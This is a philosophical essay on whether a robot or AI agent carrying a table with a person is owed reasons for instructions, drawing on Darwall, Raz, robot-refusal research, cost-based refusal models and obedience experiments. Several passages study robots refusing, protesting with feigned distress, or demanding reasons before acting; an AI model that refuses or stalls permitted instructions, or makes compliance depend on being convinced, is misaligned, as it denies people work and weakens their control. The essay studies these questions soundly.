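The energy case is closer to another of Darwall's examples. Ordinarily, nobody has standing to demand that a stranger avoid contradicting himself. But Darwall thinks that when two people are trying to work out together what to believe, each can call the other to account for errors in logic, apparently because they have taken on a common goal. Similarly, a passer-by might notice that a longer route makes no sense for carriers who want to save charge, but only the other carrier could demand an explanation.

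This doesn't mean a robot could get its authority just by joining in. In notes to a later paper, Darwall says that people who act together bind themselves by an implicit agreement, and that making such an agreement presupposes that each already has a basic authority over the other. If you start walking beside a stranger as though you were walking together, you violate that authority. So a robot would need that basic authority before it picked up the table.

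Even a question has some of the force of a demand. In the 3:AM interview *From the second person*, Darwall points out that the interviewer presupposes some standing to ask him things, and that being asked gives him at least some reason to answer. That reason falls short of a duty, and it is unclear whether it exists before anyone asks. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a kind of paradox in two of Darwall's central claims: that addressing a demand to someone gives her a reason she would otherwise lack, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. In the corridor, if asking "why left?" creates the duty to answer, we have to explain why the robot has the power to create it. If the duty already existed, the question only invokes it, and we still have to explain its source.

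### The space of reasons

A related tradition starts from what people do when they claim to know something. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that to call someone a knower is to place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to. In his view, this is different from describing her, as one might by saying that she has a fever. Robert Brandom added that this space is social, because it depends on people taking on commitments and attributing them to each other.

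Heinrichs and Knell (2021), in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, illustrate this with a conversation about the weather. When Alice says it will rain this afternoon, she commits herself to giving reasons if anyone asks and entitles Bob to rely on what she said. When Bob asks how she knows, she mentions the forecast, and when he doubts the forecast, she mentions a satellite picture. Bob can now tell Carol to cancel the barbecue, and if Carol asks why, he can refer her to Alice.

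Artificial systems can seem to do what Alice does. Heinrichs and Knell discuss systems that recommend books, a program that plays Go, and a network trained on 129,450 clinical images that matched the 21 dermatologists it was tested against in classifying skin lesions. People use the output of such systems as premises, much as Bob uses Alice's claim. But a customer can't question Amazon's system about a recommendation the way they can question a bookseller. Heinrichs and Knell conclude that these systems can't undertake commitments, so they make no real claims to knowledge and are only very sophisticated tools. Heinrichs and Knell leave open whether later systems might enter the space of reasons, and say nobody knows exactly which abilities this would take.

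Heinrichs and Knell's most obvious complaint, that the systems don't give reasons when asked, no longer applies to language models. Their other complaint, that the systems don't treat their own statements as binding, is harder to answer. When Alice says that it will rain, she also commits herself not to say that it won't. A robot that calls the left-hand corridor shorter, and a minute later calls the right-hand one shorter because its partner sounded annoyed, hasn't kept to such a commitment. If it noticed the conflict and withdrew one of the statements, it would be acting more like Alice. Brandom thinks a conversation test like Alan Turing's is an appropriate way to decide such matters. Heinrichs and Knell are sceptical, partly because much conversation consists of pleasantries, but a tester could leave those out and ask only for reasons.

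Heinrichs and Knell mainly ask whether a machine can take Alice's part and owe people reasons. A robot that asks "why left?" is in Bob's position. Besides hearing the answer, which a voice recorder could do, Bob has to hold Alice to what she said and draw conclusions that he may have to defend to Carol. If being owed a reason depends on taking part in this exchange, a robot that can't undertake commitments can't take Bob's part either.

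### A child, a company and an AI agent

These accounts and the theories that tie claims to interests suggest four conditions for standing to demand reasons. Applying them to a four-year-old helper, a removal company and a current AI agent (a language model that plans and carries out tasks) shows how differently the conditions work.

| Condition | Four-year-old | Removal company | Current AI agent |
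|---|---|---|---|
| Understands a reason | Simple ones | Yes, through its staff | Uses reasons well; whether it understands them is disputed |
| Changes course because of it | Often | Yes | Often, but sometimes only because the user insists |
| Answers for itself | Only in part | Yes, and it can pay damages | In words; people or companies bear the consequences |
| Has something at stake | Yes | Money, and its members' interests | Nothing that anyone has established |

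Requiring claim-holders to answer for themselves would exclude some who clearly have claims. A child can't fully answer for what she does, but other people plainly owe her things. Darwall's view allows for this, because he holds that competence is necessary for moral obligations and sufficient for authority, but doesn't claim that it is necessary for authority.

The law of consent makes a similar allowance. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz explain in *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) that the law treats children as unable to give valid consent, so someone who wrongs a child can't use her agreement as a defence. The child still has a claim, even though her incapacity prevents her from giving it up.

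Having a claim to a reason may take more than having a claim not to be hurt. Suppose the child is helping her father carry a rug and he says "turn left". If she points out that the door is on the right and he refuses to say why, he seems to let her down a little. Some readers will say that he owes her patience, or an upbringing in which people explain things, rather than the explanation owed to a partner. Even so, the example makes it doubtful that only fully responsible adults can be owed a reason.

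A company has no feelings, but it can have a contractual right to be told why a customer has changed the job. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) extends the idea to machines, using three conditions for responsibility from List and Philip Pettit: an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is right, and control what it does. She argues that if artificial agents meet the conditions for which people give groups rights, they should have similar rights. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes Gabriel Hallevy's bolder argument that it would be unreasonable for the criminal law to recognise corporations but not AI systems, because AI systems physically simulate human attributes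 much better.

The analogy is weakest where it depends on a company's members. Laukyte acknowledges that a group can make moral judgements through its members, while a machine has no members. She replies that nothing in principle prevents machines from developing the ability themselves. But members also matter because they have wages and savings to lose when someone breaks a contract with their company. The example of a company therefore shows that a claim-holder needn't have feelings of its own, but not that a claim can exist when nobody's interests are at stake.

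Having something at stake is also hard to define. If it means having experiences, companies don't qualify. If it means having a goal that others can frustrate, a thermostat qualifies, because someone can open a window, and Laukyte herself says that nobody would give a thermostat rights. Having experiences isn't enough for standing to demand reasons either. Heinrichs and Knell point out that people can't treat a dog as a mere tool, because it has sensations, but its owner doesn't owe it an explanation of the route, just as a parent doesn't owe one to a baby in a sling.

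The first two conditions must require more than responding to information, or even a satnav would meet them, since it changes its route when it receives news of a closed road. The AI agent can do much more than that. It can ask whether the road is also closed to pedestrians, or object that the closure doesn't affect the journey. If that counts as understanding, the agent meets both conditions, except when it changes course only because someone repeats a demand.

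Meeting all four conditions doesn't by itself entitle someone to reasons. A colleague standing in a doorway as the table passes can understand reasons, act on them and answer for himself, and he may care a great deal whether the table ends up in his office. The carriers don't owe him a reason for every turn just because he asks. Abilities can make someone eligible to hold a claim, but the claim has to come from something between the parties, such as a joint commitment or a promise.

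### The soup and the hired companion

The person may therefore owe an explanation to a capable robot, to someone else, or to both. Suppose the manager has rented the robot in the corridor from a hire company for the day. The company may want to know about anything that could damage the robot, and the manager may want to know about wasted battery charge. Someone whose door the table will block has a separate complaint. The person might owe each of them a different explanation for the same turn without owing the robot one.

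Löhr argues that a cooperob's claims and duties don't reduce to those of its owner. In his example, the robot Anita puts too much salt in the soup. If Arnold asks Anita why, it might give a good reason (it will add water later), an excuse (the measurement was wrong) or an apology. If he asks the company, it will say the algorithm still has things to learn and refer him to an engineer, who can only explain how the algorithm works. Löhr compares this to asking a neuroscientist why a boy called Timmy spilled the milk. The scientist might describe a mechanism in Timmy's brain, while Timmy would probably say something like "I forgot".

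The comparison shows that Anita may be the best one to ask, but not who owes Arnold the answer. A waiter who brings the wrong dish can explain that he misheard the order, while the restaurant's owner may know only that he is new. The customer's claim to another dish is still against the restaurant. Löhr says that the company isn't responsible for Anita's mistake, but that needs a separate argument. A company may be responsible precisely because it supplied a cook that hadn't yet learned to measure salt.

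The example also concerns what the robot owes Arnold, whereas "why left?" concerns what a person owes the robot. Like the witness in court, Anita could have a duty to explain the soup without having a claim to explanations. And when the person is the one explaining, comparing her explanations doesn't show whom she owed them to. She might tell both the robot and the manager that she wanted to pass a friend's desk, and she could have owed that explanation to either of them or to both.

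It is more useful to ask who could let her off. Darwall says that someone with a right has a special standing to demand compensation, to release the other person from paying it, and to forgive. Suppose the manager tells the person in advance that she needn't explain detours. If that settles the matter, she would have owed the explanation only to the manager. If the robot can still complain, she owes it something too. (The child complicates this test, because she can't release anyone. A parent may be able to do it for her, but should do it for her sake, while the manager can waive an explanation for any reason she likes.)

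Löhr's hired walking companion is a good case for this test. If Arnold abandons a simple robot on a hike, he answers only to the company that lent it. If he phones the company first and it tells him to leave the robot there for collection, he owes nobody anything further. If the companion is a cooperob, Löhr thinks Arnold should still have told it that he was leaving, because it makes notice a condition of cooperating with him again. Löhr justifies this condition as a way to improve their cooperation and keep an expensive robot from getting lost or damaged. The company's permission addresses the risk of loss or damage, and if Arnold never means to hike with the robot again, there is no future cooperation to protect. The robot then has a complaint only if partners owe each other notice simply as partners, and the difference between its explanations and the company's can't establish that they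 do.

### Asking on someone else's behalf

If the manager has authorised the robot to question detours, the person gives the robot an answer that she owes to the manager. The robot is then like a ticket inspector, who can demand to see a passenger's ticket even though she doesn't receive the fare.

Demanding a reason on someone else's behalf takes fewer abilities than having a claim to it oneself, since the robot needs no interests of its own. How much it must understand depends on whether it is a messenger or a deputy. A messenger only passes on someone else's demand, as a sign reading "please show your ticket" does, while a deputy decides when to make a demand and whether the answer is good enough. If the person says she is going left to let a wheelchair past, a deputy robot can accept this for the manager, and she won't have to explain herself again in the evening. If the robot can only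 record her answer, the manager may still reject it.

People who act for others can also have complaints of their own. The sergeant's authority comes from the chain of command, but a private who ignores a valid order in some sense wrongs the sergeant as well as making a mistake, as the Notre Dame review of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* explains. Whether someone who ignores the manager's robot also wrongs the robot depends on the robot's own standing, which the manager's authorisation doesn't supply. The authorisation also ends when the manager withdraws it, and it doesn't entitle the robot to demand anything from the manager herself.

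Sarathy and colleagues mostly raise questions about robots that consent or protest. They take no position on whether robots are agents in the philosophical sense and don't propose giving them any legal status. They say that on a narrow view of robot rights, a robot's consent doesn't matter, so people might presume it more freely or override the robot's objections. In their example, someone shouts expletives at a robot assistant. Some people would call the robot's consent irrelevant because it is a machine, but Sarathy and colleagues report the counter-argument that the abuse sets the wrong tone and could distress an onlooker. They ask whether the robot should defend itself and protest, but don't answer.

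If the onlooker is the one harmed, the robot protests on her behalf, and the shouter owes her the apology. Similarly, a robot in the corridor that objects to going left because a table would block someone's door may be objecting on behalf of a person neither carrier has met. Sarathy and colleagues want designers to think of the people around a robot as "interactants" and not just users, because robots also deal with people who never chose to use them.

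Unlike the manager, that person hasn't appointed the robot. On Darwall's view the robot might not need an appointment, since anyone with second-personal competence can make demands as a representative of the moral community, as a bystander does when telling a man to get off someone else's foot. Giving a warning requires no authority, so a robot without that competence can still say that the table will block the door.

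## When a robot should comply, ask why or refuse

Designers have to decide how a robot responds to an instruction such as "turn left", whether or not anyone owes it an answer. A robot that silently carries out every instruction will sometimes do damage it could have prevented by speaking up, but one that asks for a reason every time may never finish helping to move a table. Roboticists have worked on this choice for more than a decade, and companies that develop AI assistants now publish rules about it.

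### Five conditions for saying "okay"

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described a program that let a small humanoid robot, a Nao, turn down spoken commands and explain why. They distinguish understanding a directive from accepting it, since a robot can understand that someone wants a package delivered and still have grounds to say no. Before accepting a directive to do X, they propose, a robot should check five conditions:

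1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X, now and normally?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

When the Nao robot hears a sentence, its program first works out whether the speaker wants the robot to do something. If so, the program looks for a stored procedure for the task. If it finds none, the robot says it doesn't know how. If it finds one, it reasons about whether to adopt the goal. If the robot tries and fails, the program looks up the cause and the robot reports it.

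Role and permission come in when the program decides whether to adopt the goal. Let α be the robot and φ the goal:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. It has an obligation when a supervisor wants something done, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. A safety rule gives it permission to decline anything that might harm an agent, including itself.

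This rule doesn't include the speaker's purpose. If a supervisor wants the table to go left and the way is safe, the robot turns left without asking why, even when the reason is missing.

### "I will catch you"

In the paper's main example, the Nao sits down and stands up when told to. The person then tells it to "walk forward". The robot first checks with its sonar, finds nothing ahead to stand on, and says that it can't do that "as there is no support ahead". When she repeats the command, the robot has already stored the belief that there is no support, so it rejects the goal without trying and answers, "But, it is unsafe." She says, "I will catch you." The robot says "okay", and the next time she tells it to walk forward, it does.

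Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the program handled her promise to catch the robot. Their safety rule allows exceptions, though, and the promise presumably counted as one, since walking off an edge wouldn't harm the robot if she caught it.

A robot that refuses to act until its partner meets a condition looks a little like Löhr's cooperob, which has standing partly because it can refuse. But the partner's promise only gives the robot a reason to believe that walking is safe. The robot never asked what the walk is for, and it doesn't find out from the promise. In the corridor, "I'll move the crates" would work the same way. The energy case is different because the robot needs to know the purpose of the detour, and a program whose only norm concerns harm could not use that information.

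### Reasons from people the robot doesn't trust

A later version of the same system shows why giving a robot a reason isn't always enough to settle whether it should comply. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), the robot checks, in order, whether the speaker has the authority to instruct it, whether it can do the task, whether it is obligated or permitted to do it, and whether doing it would violate a norm.

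In one dialogue, a person tells a robot to walk backwards, and it answers that it has no rear sensors. She says the area behind it is safe, but it replies that it can't know this "because I do not trust you". Her remark is much like "I will catch you", but this robot accepts facts it can't check only from people it trusts. Without that restriction, anyone could get past a safety rule by saying there was no danger.

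In another dialogue, someone asks the robot for a mug that belongs to a woman called Ravenna. The robot refuses and says that it needs Ravenna's permission. Under the robot's rule, only her consent would change its answer, however good the person's reason for wanting the mug.

A reason can also make up for missing authority. Scheutz and colleagues imagine a stranger telling a supermarket robot to take another aisle because this one is blocked. The robot has no duty to obey him, but it would do well to change aisles, because the reason he gives lets it treat his instruction as advice.

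These checks take time, and people usually want a robot to act at once. Scheutz and colleagues suggest that a robot in a hurry could refuse whenever it sees any chance of violating a principle, or admit that it hasn't had time to think it through. It could also ask whether the person wants it to think for longer. Openness is also a risk, because if a robot tells a stranger whom it trusts, the stranger knows whom to impersonate.

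### Putting a price on a question

Newer systems use language models to interpret instructions, and some calculate when a question is worth the interruption. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe ones and assigns a cost to each possible response:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
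| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The program has a language model classify the instruction ten times. It combines these votes with separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk to estimate the probability of each kind of instruction, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the robot knows that an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. Its expected loss is 20(1 − p) if it executes the instruction, p + 2(1 − p) if it asks, and 4p if it refuses. To minimize expected loss, the robot should refuse if p is below 40%, ask if p is between 40% and 18/19 (about 95%), and execute if p is higher.

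Derner also tries a version with higher penalties for asking, 2 for a clear instruction and 3 for an unsafe one. By the same arithmetic, the robot then executes if the probability that the instruction is clear is above about 89% and refuses if it is below 60%. The robot should therefore take more risks and refuse more often when people find questions more annoying.

The costs are an operator's preferences, not measured values. With the costs in the table, CATWAY chose to carry out none of 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions its average cost was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that just told the model the costs. CATWAY did significantly better in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons across two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot. It needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. The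 tests covered only decisions about written instructions, and no robot acted on them.

The energy case doesn't fit any of the four columns. "Turn left" is clear, the robot can do it, and nobody gets hurt, so those columns show no downside to executing it. An operator who cared about battery charge could add a column for instructions that seem to defeat the purpose of the job. The robot would then ask "why left?" for the operator's benefit whenever the likely waste outweighed the nuisance of the question.

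### What current tests reward

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can control a household robot in a socially sensible way. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in simulated homes, where residents talk to the robot and react to what it does. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of the episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%, and the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3%.

Several of the benchmark's 15 social skills concern questions and refusals. If an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may ask what the person means or make one attempt that it can easily undo. It must ask before throwing something away or touching anything private, and it fails if it asks and then ignores the answer. When a request conflicts with someone else's interests, the robot should name the conflict and suggest a compromise. For example, if one resident wants the living room cooled and another is sitting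 there with a cold, the robot might offer to cool a different room.

On average, the best models from six developers passed about 88% of the episodes on ambiguous instructions, but only 63% to 68% of the episodes in the three weakest skills, which include negotiation. In these simulated homes, the models were better at finding out what someone wants than at handling conflicts between two people's wishes.

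Kim and colleagues worked out which skills a robot needs by using situations such as carrying a table together, from which they took the ability to anticipate a partner's next move. None of their 15 skills covers asking a partner why she wants something, so a robot could get full marks without ever asking.

Other tests use plainly dangerous instructions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) uses five, including "put the can on the burner" when the can holds compressed air, and "put the screwdriver into the toaster". It gives the same models the tasks as text, in a simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concludes that refusals in chat don't carry over to robot control. The words about the can are harmless, so a robot has to connect them with what its cameras show to recognize the danger. A model's good answers in conversation are therefore weak evidence about what it will do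 when helping someone carry a table.

### How people react when a robot objects

Briggs and Scheutz also ran experiments, summarised in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured soda cans. Participants first saw the robot finish building a red tower. It knocked down the other towers when told to but protested about the red one, and if participants insisted, it began to show distress. It gave in after three repeated requests. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot throughout.

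When the robot protested about the red tower, nearly all participants who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had used all its refusals. The effect persisted when the robot wasn't humanoid, when it protested in text, and when a different robot had built the tower.

So a robot's objection can change what people do, but why they backed down is less clear. They may have thought the robot had a point, felt sorry for it, or suspected a fault. None of these reasons requires them to think they owed the robot anything.

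The wording of an objection matters too. In another experiment, 58 American adults watched videos of a robot called Pepper teaching two people to play Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper responds with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

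Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. There was weaker evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet case. But Pepper's question is an objection in polite form, so the experiment is better evidence about tone than about how people feel when a robot asks for their reasons.

A sincere question can also do harm. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a robot may have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders if it asks for clarification about an unacceptable request instead of rejecting it. If a robot is told to steal a wallet and asks "which wallet?", it suggests that it might comply. Pepper's replies didn't change what participants thought was permissible, perhaps because neither reply implied that the robot might comply.

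In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked participants to rate robots' responses in written scenes on seven-point scales. In one scene, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it, refuses while expressing worry about hurting someone, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly. Participants rated refusals that offered an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed worry as the most empathic.

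The supervisor's instruction was dangerous, so the robot was right to refuse. People might rate the robot differently if it questioned a harmless instruction. A useful experiment would have people carry a table with a robot that asked "why left?" at every corner, only when the turn seemed suspicious, or never, and would record whether people answered.

### What AI developers tell their assistants

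Under Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should generally treat a business that builds products with it like a fairly trusted employer. It should follow the business's instructions without a stated reason, provided that a legitimate reason is plausible. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather with customers. A new employee given this odd instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays.

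Claude should give a business less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases, and it should refuse some instructions whatever the reason, because they are so harmful. It may voice disagreement, even with Anthropic, and decline work that it judges sufficiently unethical. When it declines, it should say so, but it needn't always explain why. It should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down.

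Under the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from developers who build on its models, which outrank instructions from users. In the editions published in 2025, the assistant should follow applicable instructions unless something higher in the chain conflicts with them. It can raise concerns, as a conscientious employee might with a manager, but should normally respect the decision that follows. It can also ask for clarification when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

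The two documents would have much the same effect on how an assistant responds to "turn left". If the person gave no reason, the assistant would comply. If crates blocked the corridor, it would report them. If going left used more battery charge, it would say so, then usually go left if the person insisted.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they commit to do for their models. Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to Claude instead of just dictating, and will try to develop ways for Claude to register disagreement. OpenAI gives reasons for many of its rules, but the 2025 editions of those rules contain no comparable commitment to the model.

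### Why the employee comparison only goes so far

Both companies draw on what people expect of employees. In common-law countries, an employee generally has a duty to follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and her employer doesn't have to justify each one. If her manager tells her to use the left-hand corridor, she can ask why, but she normally can't refuse to move until she gets an answer.

But an employee agreed to take the job, gets paid for it and can leave. Anthropic acknowledges that these terms don't apply to Claude, and says it uses the comparison to describe a standard of conduct, not to justify that conduct as a contract would. The comparison can therefore show what good compliance looks like, but the usual explanation of why an employee owes it doesn't apply to Claude.

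In some countries, the law also entitles certain employees to written reasons if they are dismissed. An employee can therefore work for years under unexplained instructions and still have a right to an explanation when a decision seriously affects them. That right protects the employee's interest in keeping a livelihood, an interest a robot doesn't have.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot's question disrupts the work least before the carriers lift the table and most when one of them is halfway down the stairs. If the robot asks often, its questions also become less useful, because a person who has to explain every turn will start saying "just do it" without listening and may miss an important one.

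A robot that must be convinced before it acts is also harder to control. Its partner may be right but explain the reason badly, and a thief may be persuasive. When told to stop, the robot should therefore stop first and ask why afterwards, unless stopping is itself dangerous, as it might be on the stairs.

A system can question people without weakening their control if it asks before going beyond what they have authorised, because the decision stays with them. But it takes the decision away from them if it refuses to stay within those limits until someone gives it a satisfactory reason.

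If the robot complies silently, the person doesn't learn what it has noticed. Often the robot can tell her while it acts, without asking her for reasons. In the energy case, it could start turning and say "this way uses more charge", so that she can change her mind without having to explain anything. If the detour would leave the robot without enough power to finish the job, it should ask before it turns. Asking makes sense when the answer could change what the robot does and a mistake would be hard to undo. Refusal makes sense when the robot has strong evidence of serious harm and no trustworthy answer could change that, much as Roth's driver can no longer rely on directions down a street he knows is closed.

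### Permission to ask and a claim to an answer

All of this could justify building a robot that asks "why left?", and such a robot would have permission to ask. But permission to ask is different from a claim to an answer. If CATWAY's operator doubles the penalty for asking a question, the robot asks less often. That may be a mistake, and someone may get hurt because of it, but nobody would normally say the operator had wronged the robot. If the robot had a claim to reasons, the operator would need to justify stopping it from asking for what people owed it.

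Anthropic's commitment to explain itself comes closer to creating a claim, because it is a public statement about what the company will do for Claude. If a company told its staff the same thing and then gave unexplained orders, they could complain that it had broken its word. Whether Claude could have the same complaint depends on whether someone can make a promise to Claude, and publishing the commitment doesn't settle that. Either way, customers and the public could object that the company hadn't done what it said it would.

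The promise also concerns Anthropic's own reasoning, not other people's instructions. If Claude were controlling the robot in the corridor, the person at the other end of the table would not have made it that promise.

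## When the robot gives the instructions

Now suppose the person is walking backwards with her end of the table and the robot has the cameras. It has detected crates across the right-hand corridor, where she means to go, and it tells her to turn left. Turning right anyway would be foolish, since she would probably trip. It is less clear that she would be breaking an obligation, or that the robot would have standing to complain. If she asks "why left?", someone may owe her an answer, though perhaps not the robot.

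She could be bound by the robot's instructions because she agreed that it would call the turns, or because the building manager put it in charge of the route. Roth would add that partners can have authority over each other's actions without either having granted it. If none of this applies, could the robot still have authority over her simply because it knows where the crates are?

### Authority as a service

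In Joseph Raz's theory, authority depends on how well it serves the people subject to it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's, and what standing anyone has to demand this. According to his "normal justification thesis", the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating A's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement.

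The person carrying the table already has reasons to get it to the right room and to avoid breaking an ankle. If she does better on both counts by following the robot's instructions, the robot passes Raz's test where obstacles are concerned. It may still fail the test on other matters, such as whether someone working in a nearby office will mind the noise. Raz's test doesn't mention consciousness or interests, so it doesn't obviously exclude machines, although Miller would deny that a robot can issue directives in the relevant sense.

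Raz also requires that deciding correctly matter more than deciding for oneself. A program might choose someone's friends better than she does, but that wouldn't give it authority over her friendships. The condition is easier to meet when a robot tells someone which way to walk round a pile of crates, because few people care about deciding that for themselves.

Raz thinks an authoritative directive does more than add one reason to the others. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz's remark that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the robot says "left" because there may be crates on the right, a person who weighs both the instruction and the chance of crates counts the crates twice.

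She can also lose the benefit of a good guide by second-guessing it. Suppose the robot directs her through a hundred turns and gets two wrong. She overrules it ten times on a hunch and is right only once. She has corrected one of the robot's two mistakes and added nine of her own, so the table gets stuck ten times instead of twice.

She could still refuse an instruction to walk into a wall. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake is clear however small it is, while an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until somebody redoes the sum. So she could refuse clearly mistaken instructions without reconsidering the route at every corner.

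She also has to be able to tell that the robot is a good guide. Raz's theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate, and Placani criticises the theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Someone who has worked with the same robot for a month may meet the condition. But if the maker updates the robot's software overnight, her evidence from that month is about the old version.

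### Whether being right is enough

A robot could therefore satisfy Raz's thesis within a narrow area. This would give it authority there if the thesis is true, which critics deny. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that the thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind". For example, believing that he will win the lottery might cheer a man up, but that is no evidence that he will win. Similarly, the person may get on better if she treats the robot as an authority, but that doesn't show that the robot has the standing to demand that she turn.

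Suppose a neighbour is always right about the rain. Anyone who takes an umbrella when she says to stays dry, and arguing with her each morning would be silly. But someone who ignores her and gets soaked hasn't wronged her.

*The Service Conception* quotes Raz's view that duties created by an authority's command are "in some sense owed to the right-holder". That view makes it harder for a defender of Raz to reply that authority settles what a person ought to do, and that whether she owes it to anyone is a further question. If Raz is right, a robot with authority would have a claim to be obeyed, and its good eyesight alone doesn't explain why it would have one.

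Darwall's objection to this claim seems right. The robot's reliability gives the person a strong reason to comply, and even a reason to comply without checking. She might also be obliged to comply, for example because a colleague walking behind her would be crushed if she tripped. But then she owes it to the colleague, not the robot, to turn left.

If the two carriers had agreed that the robot would call the turns, the human carrier would be obliged to follow its calls because she had agreed to. The robot's competence would explain why the agreement was sensible.

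### Whether she can expect a reason

On Raz's theory, a person who insists on hearing the reasons for each directive before following it gives up much of what makes an authority useful. But Raz doesn't require anyone to keep the reasons secret, and hearing some of them is one way to find out whether the robot is reliable.

Adamo (2023) argues in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans* that a political authority is legitimate only if it makes adequate plans for its subjects and gives them a basic public justification for those plans. She is writing about states, but a similar condition for a robot might require someone to explain in advance how it chooses routes and what it ignores. The maker could do this in a manual, and the condition would not entitle the person to a reason for each turn.

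In the corridor, the robot can avoid the problem by saying "crates on the right". That takes no longer than "turn left" and lets the person decide for herself, which helps if she knows something the robot doesn't, such as that the crates are empty and easy to push aside. An unexplained "turn left" is more useful when there is no time to think, as when a stack of crates is about to fall.

If the robot gives no reason and she trips, she may well have a complaint, if only against whoever designed or deployed it.

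### Experiments on following robots

People often do what robots tell them, even when they would rather not. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave participants a deliberately tedious job, changing the extensions of image files from "jpg" to "png". The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or a Nao, the robot that Briggs and Scheutz also used. When participants tried to stop, the experimenter pressed them to carry on, with prompts modelled on those in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. The session ended after 80 minutes.

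IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of participants obeyed the person and 46% obeyed the robot. Some participants argued with the robot first. The researchers had told participants three times that they were free to leave (Young and Cormier, 2014, *Can robots be managers, too?*).

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the Nao with other machines. When a disc-shaped robot gave the instructions, 38% of participants continued, and 50% did so for a computer server with lights and sounds. The researchers found that obedience was not affected by the robot's body or by whether it seemed to act autonomously, and they suggest it may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

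*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports a more alarming result from a simulated emergency. A robot first guided each participant in a non-emergency task, and half of the participants saw it navigate badly. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. Participants could follow the robot or leave the way they had come in, and all 26 followed the robot. Robinette told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that his team had not expected this. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in.

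Later studies also find that people rely on robots too much, though not all of them find robots as persuasive as humans. In 2023, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński repeated Milgram's procedure with either a person or a robot giving the orders. In both conditions, 90% of participants went on to the last switch on what they believed was an electric shock generator. Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, said in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people still tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

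*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* extends the research from orders to advice. In its first experiment, 135 students played drone operators at 12 simulated destinations. At each one, they saw a rapid series of images and had to tell enemies from civilians, and a robot gave its opinion. As the title indicates, they trusted the robot too much. Because the robot only gave advice, the study is weaker evidence about obedience than the experiments with orders.

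### Why compliance doesn't show authority

The file-renaming experiment shows people obeying without being obliged to. Participants could leave whenever they liked, so they didn't owe it to the robot or the human experimenter to continue. Nearly half of those instructed by the robot kept going anyway.

It is also unclear whom the participants were obeying. Cormier and colleagues noted that people might assume the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd, or might transfer its authority to a person. Someone who carries on because she thinks the university wants her to is obeying the university, not the robot.

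In the evacuation, too, people's behaviour didn't match Raz's test. All the participants knew another way out, and half had just seen the robot perform badly. They followed it even though they had little reason to think this would help them escape more safely. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would put an emergency robot in a building unless it worked. That would be a reasonable guess about the people responsible for the building, but a wrong guess wouldn't give the robot authority.

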